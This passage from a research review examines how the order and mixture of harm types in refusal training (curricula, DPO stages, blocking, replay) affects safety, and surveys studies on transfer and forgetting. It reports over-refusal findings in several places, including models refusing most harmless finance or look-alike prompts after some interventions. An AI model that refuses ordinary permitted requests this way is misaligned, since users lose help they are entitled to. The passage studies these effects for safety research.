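A curriculum can also appear to help because it delays or omits difficult data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this in pretraining by taking the data that three curricula had used before reaching their best scores, shuffling it and training again. The shuffled subsets gave better results than random samples of the full data, but the same subsets in their original order did better still. Both selection and order therefore seem to have helped, at least in these three cases, which the researchers chose because the curricula had peaked early.

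Order might also affect stability more than peak performance. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), models learned to write code for neural networks. Training in random order usually reached the same best score as the curriculum, but after one epoch the randomly trained model failed all fifteen attempts. This never happened with the curriculum.

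The reason to begin with easy tasks is clearer in reinforcement learning, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) includes runs in which a model trained only on hard tasks had zero accuracy even on trivial ones. This is less of a concern in refusal training, because supervised fine-tuning and DPO supply the safe answer, and most models can produce a flat refusal by chance.

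### A curriculum for safety training

Kumar and colleagues built their training set from 92,840 preference pairs in two public collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. A language model classified 87.2% of the "rejected" answers in HH-RLHF as safe, because the dataset's annotators had often rejected answers for being unhelpful. The researchers kept only the 10,931 pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

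The researchers trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B modified to remove their built-in refusals. Before training, these versions gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the requests in each of three outside benchmarks. They trained each model three times with each method, using a different random seed each time.

Their method, Staged-Competence, combines a difficulty score, a growing pool of eligible examples and staged updates to the reference model.

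The score depends on what the model does before safety training. The model writes its own answer $\hat y$ to each request, and a text encoder turns that answer, the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$ into vectors. The score is

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-}),$$

where each $e$ is a vector and the cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. Suppose the model responds to a request for a phishing email by writing one. If its answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the unsafe answer and 0.3 to the safe one, the score is −0.5, and the pair counts as hard. If the model had instead warned about phishing, the similarities might be 0.3 and 0.6, giving a score of 0.3 and an easier pair.

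The program sorts the pairs by this score and gives each a difficulty $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. At step $t$ of $T$, it draws only from pairs whose difficulty is at most

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}.$$

With $c_0$ set to 0.01, the pool contains the easiest half of the pairs after a quarter of the training steps and the easiest 71% after half of them. Platanios and colleagues developed this schedule in 2019 for machine translation. The square root slows the pool's growth as training goes on, which gives the model more time with each new set of hard examples.

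The full method also divides the sorted pairs into three equal buckets and trains on them one at a time, starting a new growing pool in each. After each stage, the latest model replaces the frozen reference model in the DPO loss. This part comes from Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues introduced in 2024 for general helpfulness.

In the original Curri-DPO, each prompt has four answers ranked by a person or a language model. The best answer forms an easy pair with the worst, a medium pair with the third-best and a hard pair with the second-best. This ranking doesn't measure difficulty between prompts, so Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs within each stage. Kumar and colleagues kept the stages and the shuffling for their comparison but used their own score to sort the pairs.

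The table gives harmful response rates, averaged over the three benchmarks and three seeds.

| Method | Llama | Qwen | Yi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO (stages, shuffled within each) | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
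| Staged-Competence (stages and growing pool) | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence kept over-refusal close to zero and made the models more resistant to jailbreak attacks, but it lowered their MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.0 points. A language model judged the answers and agreed with human annotators on 93% of 200 sampled answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements it had missed a harmful answer, so the true rates of harmful answers are probably a little higher for every method.

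### How much of the improvement came from order

The full method lowered the mean harmful response rate from 23.5% to 9.9%, a drop of 13.6 points. Changing only the order lowered it to 19.3%, a drop of 4.2 points, or about 31% of the full method's reduction.

That 4.2-point drop is fairly convincing for two of the models. On AdvBench, one of the three benchmarks, Llama's rate fell from 15.6% to 8.5%, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most one point. The evidence for Qwen is weaker. Its average rate fell by 3.7 points, but its results with standard DPO had standard deviations of five to ten points on the individual benchmarks.

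Easy-to-hard order made almost no difference on held-out pairs from the training data. Averaged over the models, standard DPO gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one in 86.2% of these pairs, compared with 86.3% for the ordered version. A test on familiar data could therefore miss an effect that appears on outside prompts. The comparison with outside prompts isn't exact, because the pairs test choosing between two given answers rather than writing one.

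The growing pool had the largest effect. It lowered the rate by almost ten points by itself, and by about nine when added to the staged method. But it also changes how often the model trains on each pair. If the program draws evenly from the pool and $c_0$ is treated as zero, a pair of difficulty $d$ becomes eligible after a fraction $d^2$ of the steps. Compared with random shuffling, its expected number of appearances changes by a factor of

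$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}} = 2(1-d).$$

In the one-stage version, the easiest quarter of the pairs would get about 44% of all draws and the hardest quarter about 6%. This is a large change in the training mixture, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from it. In the full method, each bucket gets a third of the training, so the imbalance occurs only within buckets.

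In Wu and colleagues' noisy data, much of the curriculum's success came from leaving out mislabelled images, which tended to count as hard. That explanation is less likely here. A pair with its safe and unsafe labels reversed would usually count as easy under Kumar and colleagues' score, because a compliant model's answer would resemble the harmful answer labelled "chosen". The growing pool would then show the model such pairs more often.

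The staged updates also change more than the order. DPO updates the model strongly on a pair when the model has moved little from the reference, and more weakly after that. The strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the expression in brackets in the DPO loss. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $\Delta$ is zero, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it falls to about 0.05 by the time $\Delta$ reaches 30. Replacing the reference with the latest model returns $\Delta$ to zero and the factor to 0.5. Kumar and colleagues saw the gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe answers jump at each stage boundary, so the method may work partly by training the model harder.

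A run with randomly filled stages would help separate these effects, but Kumar and colleagues did not include one. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) included one in its work on general preferences. Standard DPO averaged 8.15, training in nine randomly filled stages averaged 8.08, and training in stages sorted by one measure of difficulty averaged 8.28. The result was consistent over five random seeds. Staging by itself did not help there, which makes it more plausible that sorting also contributed to the safety results.

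Kumar and colleagues also did not test a hard-to-easy order. Their results show that one easy-to-hard order beat random order, but a hard-to-easy order might have done as well or better, as it did on some of Jia and colleagues' mathematics tests.

It is also unclear how the benefit changes with model size. In single runs on three sizes of Qwen3, the full method's advantage over standard DPO grew from 1.6 points with 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points with 8 billion. In pretraining, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) found that the stabilizing effects of its curricula were strongest in the smallest models and had mostly faded at 410 million parameters. The advantage of Dai and colleagues' method over random order showed no steady trend between 160 million and 1.7 billion parameters, ranging from about 0.4 to 3.5 points across two data sets and two versions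 of the method.

There was also much less room for improvement when Kumar and colleagues started from the ordinary releases of the same three models, which already had safety training. After standard DPO, these models gave harmful answers to at most 6.7% of the requests in any benchmark. Staged-Competence lowered these rates slightly or left them at zero.

### Harm types with few training examples

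Kumar and colleagues also compared results by harm category. The table gives harmful response rates for all three models combined.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
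| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| All categories under 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All categories of 5% or more | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The harmful response rate fell by 22.2 points in the categories with little training data and by 12.1 points in the others. Kumar and colleagues emphasize this difference, but much of it reflects the higher starting rate in the categories with little data. Proportionally, the rate fell by 75% in those categories and by 73% in the rest, so the method seems to have helped both groups about equally. This is encouraging for transfer because the benefit did not depend on having many examples of a category.

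These figures describe the full method. The run that changed only the order has no matching breakdown, so its 4.2-point improvement might have come mainly from categories with plenty of training data.

### When a difficulty order is also a category order

Sorting training examples by difficulty can also partly sort them by harm type. Elgaar and Amiri found a similar problem when they sorted pretraining text by three linguistic measures, including word frequency. The frequency order tended to put computer code near the beginning, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages near the end. They therefore could not separate the effect of linguistic difficulty from that of moving between sources.

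Harm types probably differ in difficulty too. After standard DPO, Kumar and colleagues' models gave harmful answers to fraud requests about five times as often as to requests involving hate, harassment or violence. The small number of fraud examples must explain part of that gap, but fraud may also be harder to refuse because many fraudulent requests resemble ordinary business writing.

The form of the safe answers could create a similar pattern. Kumar and colleagues' score compares whole answers, so it may reflect subject matter as well as safety. A safe answer to a request about self-harm might discuss the subject and suggest where to get help, which could make it fairly similar to the model's own answer. A flat refusal of a malware request would have little in common with a page of code. Self-harm would then tend to come early in the curriculum and malware late, even if the model was equally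 willing to answer both.

Suppose a data set has 150 harassment requests and 150 fraud requests, and the harassment requests are usually easier. The easiest third might contain 80 harassment and 20 fraud requests, the middle third 50 of each, and the hardest third 20 harassment and 80 fraud. Training from easy to hard would begin with mostly harassment and end with mostly fraud. A one-stage growing pool would also change the overall proportions. By the formula above, about 63% of its draws would be harassment requests instead of half.

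Kumar and colleagues report each category's share of the whole training set but not its share of each difficulty bucket. Their order-only result could therefore include an effect of grouping harm types, which could have helped or hurt. A hard-to-easy run alone would not separate the effects of difficulty order and grouping, because it would also reverse the order of the harm types.

An engineer can avoid much of this overlap by sorting examples by difficulty within each harm type and giving every bucket the same mix of types. *Development and Comparison of Scoring Functions in Curriculum Learning* (2022) used this approach for ordinary classification, keeping the balance of classes fixed as harder examples entered training. Applied to refusals, it would mix the harm types throughout the curriculum, much like the order that did best in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where difficulty rose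 steadily while the subjects alternated.

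## Does refusal learned on one harm type carry over to others?

The order of harm types in training can affect how a model handles an unfamiliar type only if some of what it learned carries over. If training on harassment alone taught a model to refuse every kind of harmful request, adding other categories in any order would change nothing. If nothing carried over, no order would help with a request about an unfamiliar harm such as poaching. Order can matter most when carryover is partial, so that one category teaches part of refusal and the rest depends on which other categories the model has seen.

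### Training on a single harm type

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, came close to measuring whether refusal learned on one harm type carries over to others. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a pretrained language model, on ordinary instructions to get a "helpful-only" model with no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

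They then trained copies of this model, each on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. For the "broad" copies, the safety examples covered the usual range of harm types, including weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. For the "narrow" copies, they covered only harassment or only illegal activity. A larger model wrote the safe answers by repeatedly criticizing and revising harmful drafts according to a "constitution", a list of ten principles. The researchers used four constitutions, based on consequences, duty, virtue, and subordination to humans, so there were four broad models and eight narrow ones.

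The researchers screened each narrow data set for one other harm type. Two language models checked 700 harassment requests for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The same kind of check on 700 illegal-activity requests found no misinformation.

All 12 models were much safer than the original. Even the worst narrow model, which was trained on harassment with the subordinate constitution, had a harmful response rate of 35.8%, about 56 percentage points lower than the original model's. But every narrow model was less safe than the broad model with the same constitution. The narrow models' rates ranged from 9.5% to 35.8%, and the broad models' from 4.4% to 15.8%.

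The table gives harmful response rates on the two screened-out types. Before safety training, the rate was 97.6% on chemical and biological requests and 90.7% on misinformation.

| Test requests | Safety training | Consequences | Duty | Virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Harassment only | 31.9% | 36.7% | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| | Broad | 13.8% | 7.6% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
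| Misinformation | Illegal activity only | 24.4% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| | Broad | 5.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 24.1% |

Training on one harm type can produce most of the improvement that broad training does, even on a type with a very different subject. Averaged over the constitutions, training on harassment produced about two thirds of broad training's improvement on chemical and biological requests. Training on illegal activity produced 86% of broad training's improvement on misinformation.

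Changing the training order would not necessarily close the remaining gap. The broad models had trained on the tested harm types, so part of their lead comes from direct practice. Measuring what the other harm types contribute would require a model trained on every type except the tested one, which this study does not have.

The narrow models also give a rough idea of how much damage blocking could do. If a blocked run ended on harassment and the model forgot everything from the earlier blocks, it would resemble the harassment-only models. Those models gave harmful responses to an average of 24.8% of the 240 requests, compared with 8.6% for the broad models. If the run ended on illegal activity, the figure would be 13.1%. The comparison is loose because the last block of a real run would probably have fewer than 500 examples. Still, the choice of the last category might matter about as much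 as the choice between blocking and mixing.

Refusal training on illegal activity may have worked better partly because the category is so wide. Models trained on it gave harmful answers to 4.8% to 14.3% of chemical and biological requests, much like the broad models. But the researchers had screened that training set only for misinformation, so it could have included requests about making drugs or weapons.

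The drops from the original model are far too large to be due to chance. Differences between constitutions are less certain, because the researchers appear to have trained each model only once, and in their significance tests they count five answers to the same request as five separate observations. They also report no test of over-refusal. The narrow models may have become more cautious about anything that sounded suspicious, although the 500 helpful examples should have limited this.

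The safe answers may also have helped by giving reasons, such as the pain that a ruined reputation would cause a colleague. The models seem to have learned this reasoning along with the refusal. The harassment-only model with the duty-based constitution agreed with 96% of statements expressing duty-based ethics, up from 63% before safety training. Del Pinal and colleagues explain this with the "persona selection" hypothesis, which holds that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining and that fine-tuning brings out one of them. A character who objects to harassment on principle would probably object to chemical weapons as well. Short, fixed refusals state no such principle and might carry over less well, but the study did not test them.

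### Restoring refusal with one example

Refusal can carry over from even less data if the model has learned it before. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took models with ordinary safety training, damaged that training by fine-tuning them on harmful examples, and then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal of a request about getting around security checks. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests of many kinds. A Llama model complied with 1.5% of these originally, 95.5% after the harmful fine-tuning, and none after training on the one refusal. For a Qwen model, the rates were 12.1%, 98.8% and 10.0%.

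This is strong evidence that refusals of different harm types have something in common. But the researchers used an optimization procedure to pick the example from 256 candidates, so an arbitrarily chosen refusal might have less effect. More importantly for the order of training, the models had already learned to refuse many types of harm, and the single example may only have reactivated that learning.

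Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. First-time refusal training may also build on this existing tendency, which may help explain why refusal learned from only 500 harassment examples carried over so well to other harm types.

### Shared parameters for harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked inside the model for what different harm types have in common. They estimated how much each parameter helped the model write harmful answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the most important of the rest to zero. These made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks, and kept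 most of their general ability. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen parameters of similar size had almost no effect.

To test whether harm types share these parameters, the researchers identified them from one type and measured harmful answers in another. They first removed examples that belonged to both types, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing transfer from malware to privacy violation. Targeting the parameters identified from one type substantially reduced harmful answers in almost every other type, including from malware to hate speech. The parameters for malware and physical harm also overlapped considerably, while harmful answers and trivia questions shared almost no important parameters.

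The experiment shows that models need these parameters to write harmful answers as they normally do, but not that the parameters are sufficient. Orgad and colleagues say they have found only part of the mechanism.

The finding also concerns how models write harmful answers rather than how they refuse. When the researchers looked for the parameters behind refusal, they found a largely separate set, and impairing either ability left the other intact. So harm types could share parameters for harmful answers even if a model had to learn refusal one type at a time. The study supports a common basis for harm in general, but it provides little evidence about how far a newly learned refusal will spread to other harm types.

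In successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, an openly documented model, the shared parameters were much easier to separate from general ability after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. Removing them with the model's refusals disabled and a fixed limit on lost accuracy cut harmfulness by 94.1% after DPO, compared with 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO may therefore change more than refusals. If so, an order effect in one kind of training might not appear in the other. Orgad and colleagues caution that it would take a controlled experiment to show that DPO caused the change.

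The separation was also stronger in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that harmful abilities become more widely shared in larger models. If refusal followed the same pattern, an experiment on a small model would overstate how much category order matters.

Sharing across harm types can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After the researchers removed the harmful-answer parameters from a Llama model, it refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. Training that carries over well to unfamiliar harms might cause similar over-refusal.

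### One direction for harm, or many

Other researchers have looked for a shared representation of different harm types in a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction. Comparing the direction for fraud with the one for malware shows how similarly the model represents them.

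In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to weapons, and took a direction from each classifier. In all but one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among these directions. This suggests that the model represents nearly all harm in the same way.

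The 55 directions are probably less similar than they appear. Each classifier learned from ten harmful requests, and all of them used the same ten ordinary instructions as the harmless comparison. Anything distinctive about those ten instructions, such as their style or subject, would have made all 55 directions more alike. When Shah and colleagues removed each direction and trained new classifiers, the new ones were also accurate, so the first set had not captured everything the model represents about harm.

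*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched in topic and wording, with 100 pairs for each of 11 categories. The researchers computed a direction for each category and subtracted the part it shared with a general harm direction. They then added the remainder to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether those requests could cause harm.

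The effect varied by category. The leftover signals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made harmless requests look harmful much more often in all three models. Those for fraud and malware had little or no effect. If this carries over to refusal training, refusals of fraud and malware requests would rely mainly on the shared harm signal, while harassment would have a substantial signal of its own. That would fit Del Pinal and colleagues' finding that harassment was the less useful category to train on, though they used a different model and only two categories.

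Adding a category-specific signal at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal at later layers. Training on a category-specific signal could therefore indirectly affect refusal of other harm types.

### A shared core with local differences

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to assist with crime, write hate speech, give professional advice and answer questions with missing information. The directions for these kinds of refusal were clearly different, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction. Yet strengthening any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused,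 for example by citing the law or expressing confusion.

When the researchers broke the activations down into simpler features, they found a small core shared by many kinds of refusal and many other features specific to particular styles or subjects. A direction computed from a balanced mixture of all 11 kinds also accounted for far more refusals than most directions computed from a single kind. The mixture probably averages out the differences between kinds and leaves the core, much as the case for mixing predicts. But the researchers computed these directions from models that were already trained, so the result does not show that training on a mixture makes the core easier to learn.

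Features specific to one kind of refusal can still affect whether a model refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that removing the features for either of two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B mainly reduced refusals of that kind. One kind was refusing to reveal the model's hidden instructions, and requests for those differ more from ordinary harmful requests than fraud requests do from malware requests.

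### Recognizing harm and acting on it

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and another for refusal just before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and had largely diverged by the late layers. They found the same pattern in five model families.

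This separation suggests that a pretrained model may already recognize many kinds of harm, and that refusal training mainly has to link that recognition to refusal. If training links refusal to a general harm signal, examples from one category could be enough, and the model would then refuse a poaching request because it already recognizes the harm. If training links refusal to signals about particular topics, the model would need examples from each topic.

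Signals for different harm types do not always have the same effect on refusal. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, adding the hate and harassment signal to a Qwen model raised its harm judgments on harmless requests by 60.6 points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. Adding the illegal activity signal raised harm judgments by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. A model may therefore recognize a new harm without refusing the request.

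Models may also differ in what refusal depends on. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares four models and finds that refusal tracked harm specifically in two of them, though the evidence for one of those is only correlational. In the third, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear. So an order effect found in one family of models might not hold in another.

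### What sharing predicts about order

These studies either compared models trained on different data or examined models after training. None varied the order of harm types during training, so any conclusions about order are inferences.

If refusal depends only on a component shared across harm types, and every example strengthens it by about the same amount, the order of examples makes no difference, as in the earlier example where training on either category increases refusal. The case for mixing is that these amounts may not be equal, because a long block of fraud examples might mainly strengthen features specific to fraud.

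Category-specific components, by contrast, depend on which categories the training data cover and may fade when the model trains on something else. Suppose a run has four categories with 25 steps each. Each step on a category adds one unit of refusal strength for that category, and each step on another category removes 1% of its current strength. The table shows how many of its 25 units each category keeps.

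| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 47% | 61% | 78% | 100% | 71% |
| Alternating every step | 69% | 70% | 71% | 71% | 70% |

Blocking and mixing harm types produce almost the same average refusal strength, but blocking spreads it very unevenly across categories. On this account, a held-out category has no refusal strength of its own, so refusal depends on what carries over from similar categories. Refusal of election disinformation might carry over from fraud, and would then be much stronger if fraud were trained last rather than first.

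Mixing would probably still lead to fewer harmful answers overall. Once a model refuses nearly all requests of one type, strengthening that refusal further prevents few harmful answers, while an equal weakening on another type could allow many. However, the 1% rate of forgetting in the example is invented, and at a much lower rate the difference between grouping and mixing would disappear.

Coverage of harm types in the training data could matter more than their order if category-specific components are important. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened a safety classifier unevenly, and attacks succeeded more often in 14 of 22 harm categories. Some categories that had been fully secure, such as chemical and biological harm, changed little. The researchers suggest that the original training data covered these categories better,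 but they did not test this by varying the coverage. Kumar and colleagues' improvements in rarely trained categories show that a few examples of a type can help a lot, but not how much of the benefit came from training on other types.

If both components matter, as Joad and colleagues' results suggest, training order should have a fairly small average effect on held-out categories. The effect should be larger for categories that resemble one early block and little else in the training data. For example, a model trained on harassment first and malware last might handle a request about poaching about as well as a model trained on mixed data, but do worse on a request to humiliate a stranger in a way its training never covered.

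## Does later training erase earlier refusals?

A model trained on one harm type at a time, starting with fraud, sees its last fraud example long before training ends. If the later blocks erased its fraud refusals, mixing harm types would have a clear advantage. In the mathematics experiments of Chen and colleagues, most of the benefit of interleaving came from avoiding that kind of loss. But in most experiments that show forgetting, the later training was unrelated or contrary to the earlier training. A block of malware refusals also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, so it may strengthen the model's fraud refusals instead of erasing them.

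### How a network forgets

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 sums that involve adding 1 (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9). Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of the new training, the network got 20% of the old sums right. Five rounds later it got 1% right, and by round 15 it got none.

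The network stores everything it learns in the same weights. Training on the new sums changes those weights to lower a loss that does not include errors on the old sums. As French points out, shared weights also give networks their ability to generalize. If refusals of fraud and malware used entirely separate weights, a block of malware training could not damage the fraud refusals, but fraud training could not help the network refuse malware requests either.

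Some forgetting is shallow. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network could often relearn very quickly what it seemed to have lost completely, though later work found exceptions. Shallow forgetting may explain why the model described earlier recovered its refusals after training on a single example.

Networks also forget less when they have already learned the regularities of a domain. McRae and Hetherington trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain before teaching it anything in sequence, and the catastrophic forgetting disappeared. According to French, new examples then closely resemble ones the network has already learned, so learning them changes the network little.

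Ruiz-Garcia (2021), in *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer*, repeated McCloskey and Cohen's experiment using a network with only 16 adjustable parameters, designed to add binary numbers column by column. The loss on both sets of sums fell during 2,000 training steps on the first set and kept falling during 2,000 steps on the second, so the later training also improved performance on the earlier sums.

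In a harder version, Ruiz-Garcia trained the network on one random sum at a time, for 50 steps each. At first, fitting each sum made the network worse at others. In a typical run, it began to improve steadily on unfamiliar sums after about eight sums, but a few of the 70 runs took around 100 sums. This network could learn little except addition, so the experiment shows only that later blocks can rehearse earlier ones. A language model has many other ways to fit a block of refusals.

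### Replay and its relation to interleaving

Replay reduces forgetting by mixing saved examples from earlier training into later training. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several versions on language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests and then trained on a customer's data. Their best method, dark experience replay, saves each harmful prompt $x$ together with the safe model's raw output scores $z$. The loss for later training is

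$$\text{loss on the new data} + \lambda\,\|f_\theta(x) - z\|^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the current model's scores and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the program penalizes any departure from the saved ones.

Another method they tested, A-GEM, uses the saved examples only as a check. The program computes the gradient on the new data, $g_{\text{new}}$, and the gradient on the saved safety examples, $g_{\text{safe}}$. If their dot product is negative, a small step on the new data would raise the loss on the safety examples, so the program removes the conflicting part:

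$$g_{\text{new}} \leftarrow g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The same dot product indicates whether training on one harm type would erase or reinforce earlier training on another. In the earlier two-parameter example, training on a fraud request changes the parameters by (1, 2), and training on a malware request changes them by (1, −2). The dot product is 1 − 4 = −3, so a malware step undoes some of the fraud training. If the two types had more in common, with changes of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the dot product would be 4 − 1 = 3. A malware step would then also lower the loss on fraud, even with no fraud request in the batch.

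Interleaving is, in effect, the most frequent form of replay. When every batch contains one request from each of four harm types, the model trains on every type at every step. Replay, however, can only reuse examples the model has already trained on, so the first block still contains a single harm type. Replay also usually repeats the saved examples, which gives them a larger share of the training.

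Learning things together can have lasting effects that later practice does not reproduce. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after eight seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the eight-second one. But rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French thinks a simple neural network would behave almost the same way.

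### Safety training before and after other tasks

*Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared safety training followed by task training with the reverse order. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each of the nine pairings of three safety tasks with three question-answering tasks. Every task had 2,261 examples, and each result is an average of three runs. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on its first task after training on the second, averaged over the three question-answering tasks.

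| Safety task | Safety accuracy lost when safety came first | Question-answering accuracy lost when safety came second |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing toxic statements | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| Avoiding social bias | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Responding well to complaints about unsafe remarks | 2.8 | −0.2 |

The safety task lost more in all nine pairs, an average of 17.9 points compared with 3.8 for question answering. The largest losses came after training on tasks with a similar format. Accuracy on the bias task, which is multiple-choice, fell by 43 and 47 points after training on other multiple-choice questions, and accuracy on toxic-or-not judgments fell by 38 points after training on yes-or-no questions. Fraud and malware refusals also share a format, but the correct response to both kinds of request is to refuse.

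Ung and colleagues explain part of the difference by the shape of the loss. At the end of the first task, the gradient is close to zero, so the damage from a later change $\Delta\theta$ in the parameters depends mainly on curvature:

$$\text{rise in first-task loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \le \tfrac12\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the first-task loss and $\rho(H)$ is its largest eigenvalue, which measures how sharply the loss can rise. Training on the toxicity and bias tasks ended in sharper minima than training on the question-answering tasks, and sharper minima correlated with more forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.85). A higher learning rate in the second task, which moves the parameters further, also caused more forgetting.

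The losses were uneven within a single safety task. Accuracy in judging statements about Muslims fell more than for any other group, whichever question-answering task came second. In the worst case, it fell about ten points more than the average. If refusal training in blocks caused similar losses, an average harmful response rate could hide a serious decline in refusals for one harm type. But Ung and colleagues mostly tested whether models chose the right label, so their results are only weak evidence of how many refusals a model would lose.

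### Six orders of three tasks

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* measures harmful answers directly. The researchers took versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that already had some safety training and fine-tuned them on code generation, German summarization and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They tried all six task orders, with and without replay, and tested the final models on 240 harmful requests.

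Replay shuffled the same 500 saved examples into each task's training data, where they made up 9.1% of the total. These were 350 refusals of harmful requests and 150 helpful answers to harmless ones. The replay results in the table come from a method that trains on the saved answers and also keeps the model's output scores on those examples close to the original model's. Each figure is the harmful response rate averaged over the two orders that end on the same task.

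| Last task | Mistral, no replay | Mistral, replay | Llama, no replay | Llama, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 62.5% | 8.3% | 22.1% | 1.5% |
| Summarization | 68.1% | 7.5% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| Science questions | 75.4% | 6.5% | 47.7% | 1.0% |

Before this fine-tuning, the rates were 52.1% for Mistral and 5.8% for Llama. Without replay, every task order made both models less safe, by an average of 16.6 points for Mistral and 27.7 for Llama. The last task made a large difference. Llama's rate was only 10.4% right after it trained on science questions as the first task, compared with 47.7% when they came last.

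Replaying old examples nearly removed the effect of order. The gap between the best and worst of the six orders shrank from 18 points to under three for Mistral, and from 33 points to just over one for Llama. Rates close to zero can't differ much, but Mistral's results suggest that including a modest share of old examples can make the order of new material matter much less.

Besides preserving what the models knew, training on replayed refusals taught Mistral to refuse many requests for the first time, since it had originally complied with about half of the harmful ones. Mistral also became much too cautious, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones rose from 13.0% to 61.5%. When the researchers only kept the output scores close to the original model's and did not train on the saved answers, over-refusal rose to just 18.1%, but the harmful response rate stayed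 at 46.7% (averages over three of the orders). In a smaller comparison on two orders, replaying equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised the harmful response rate by 1 to 6 points.

### Which safety examples to mix in, and when

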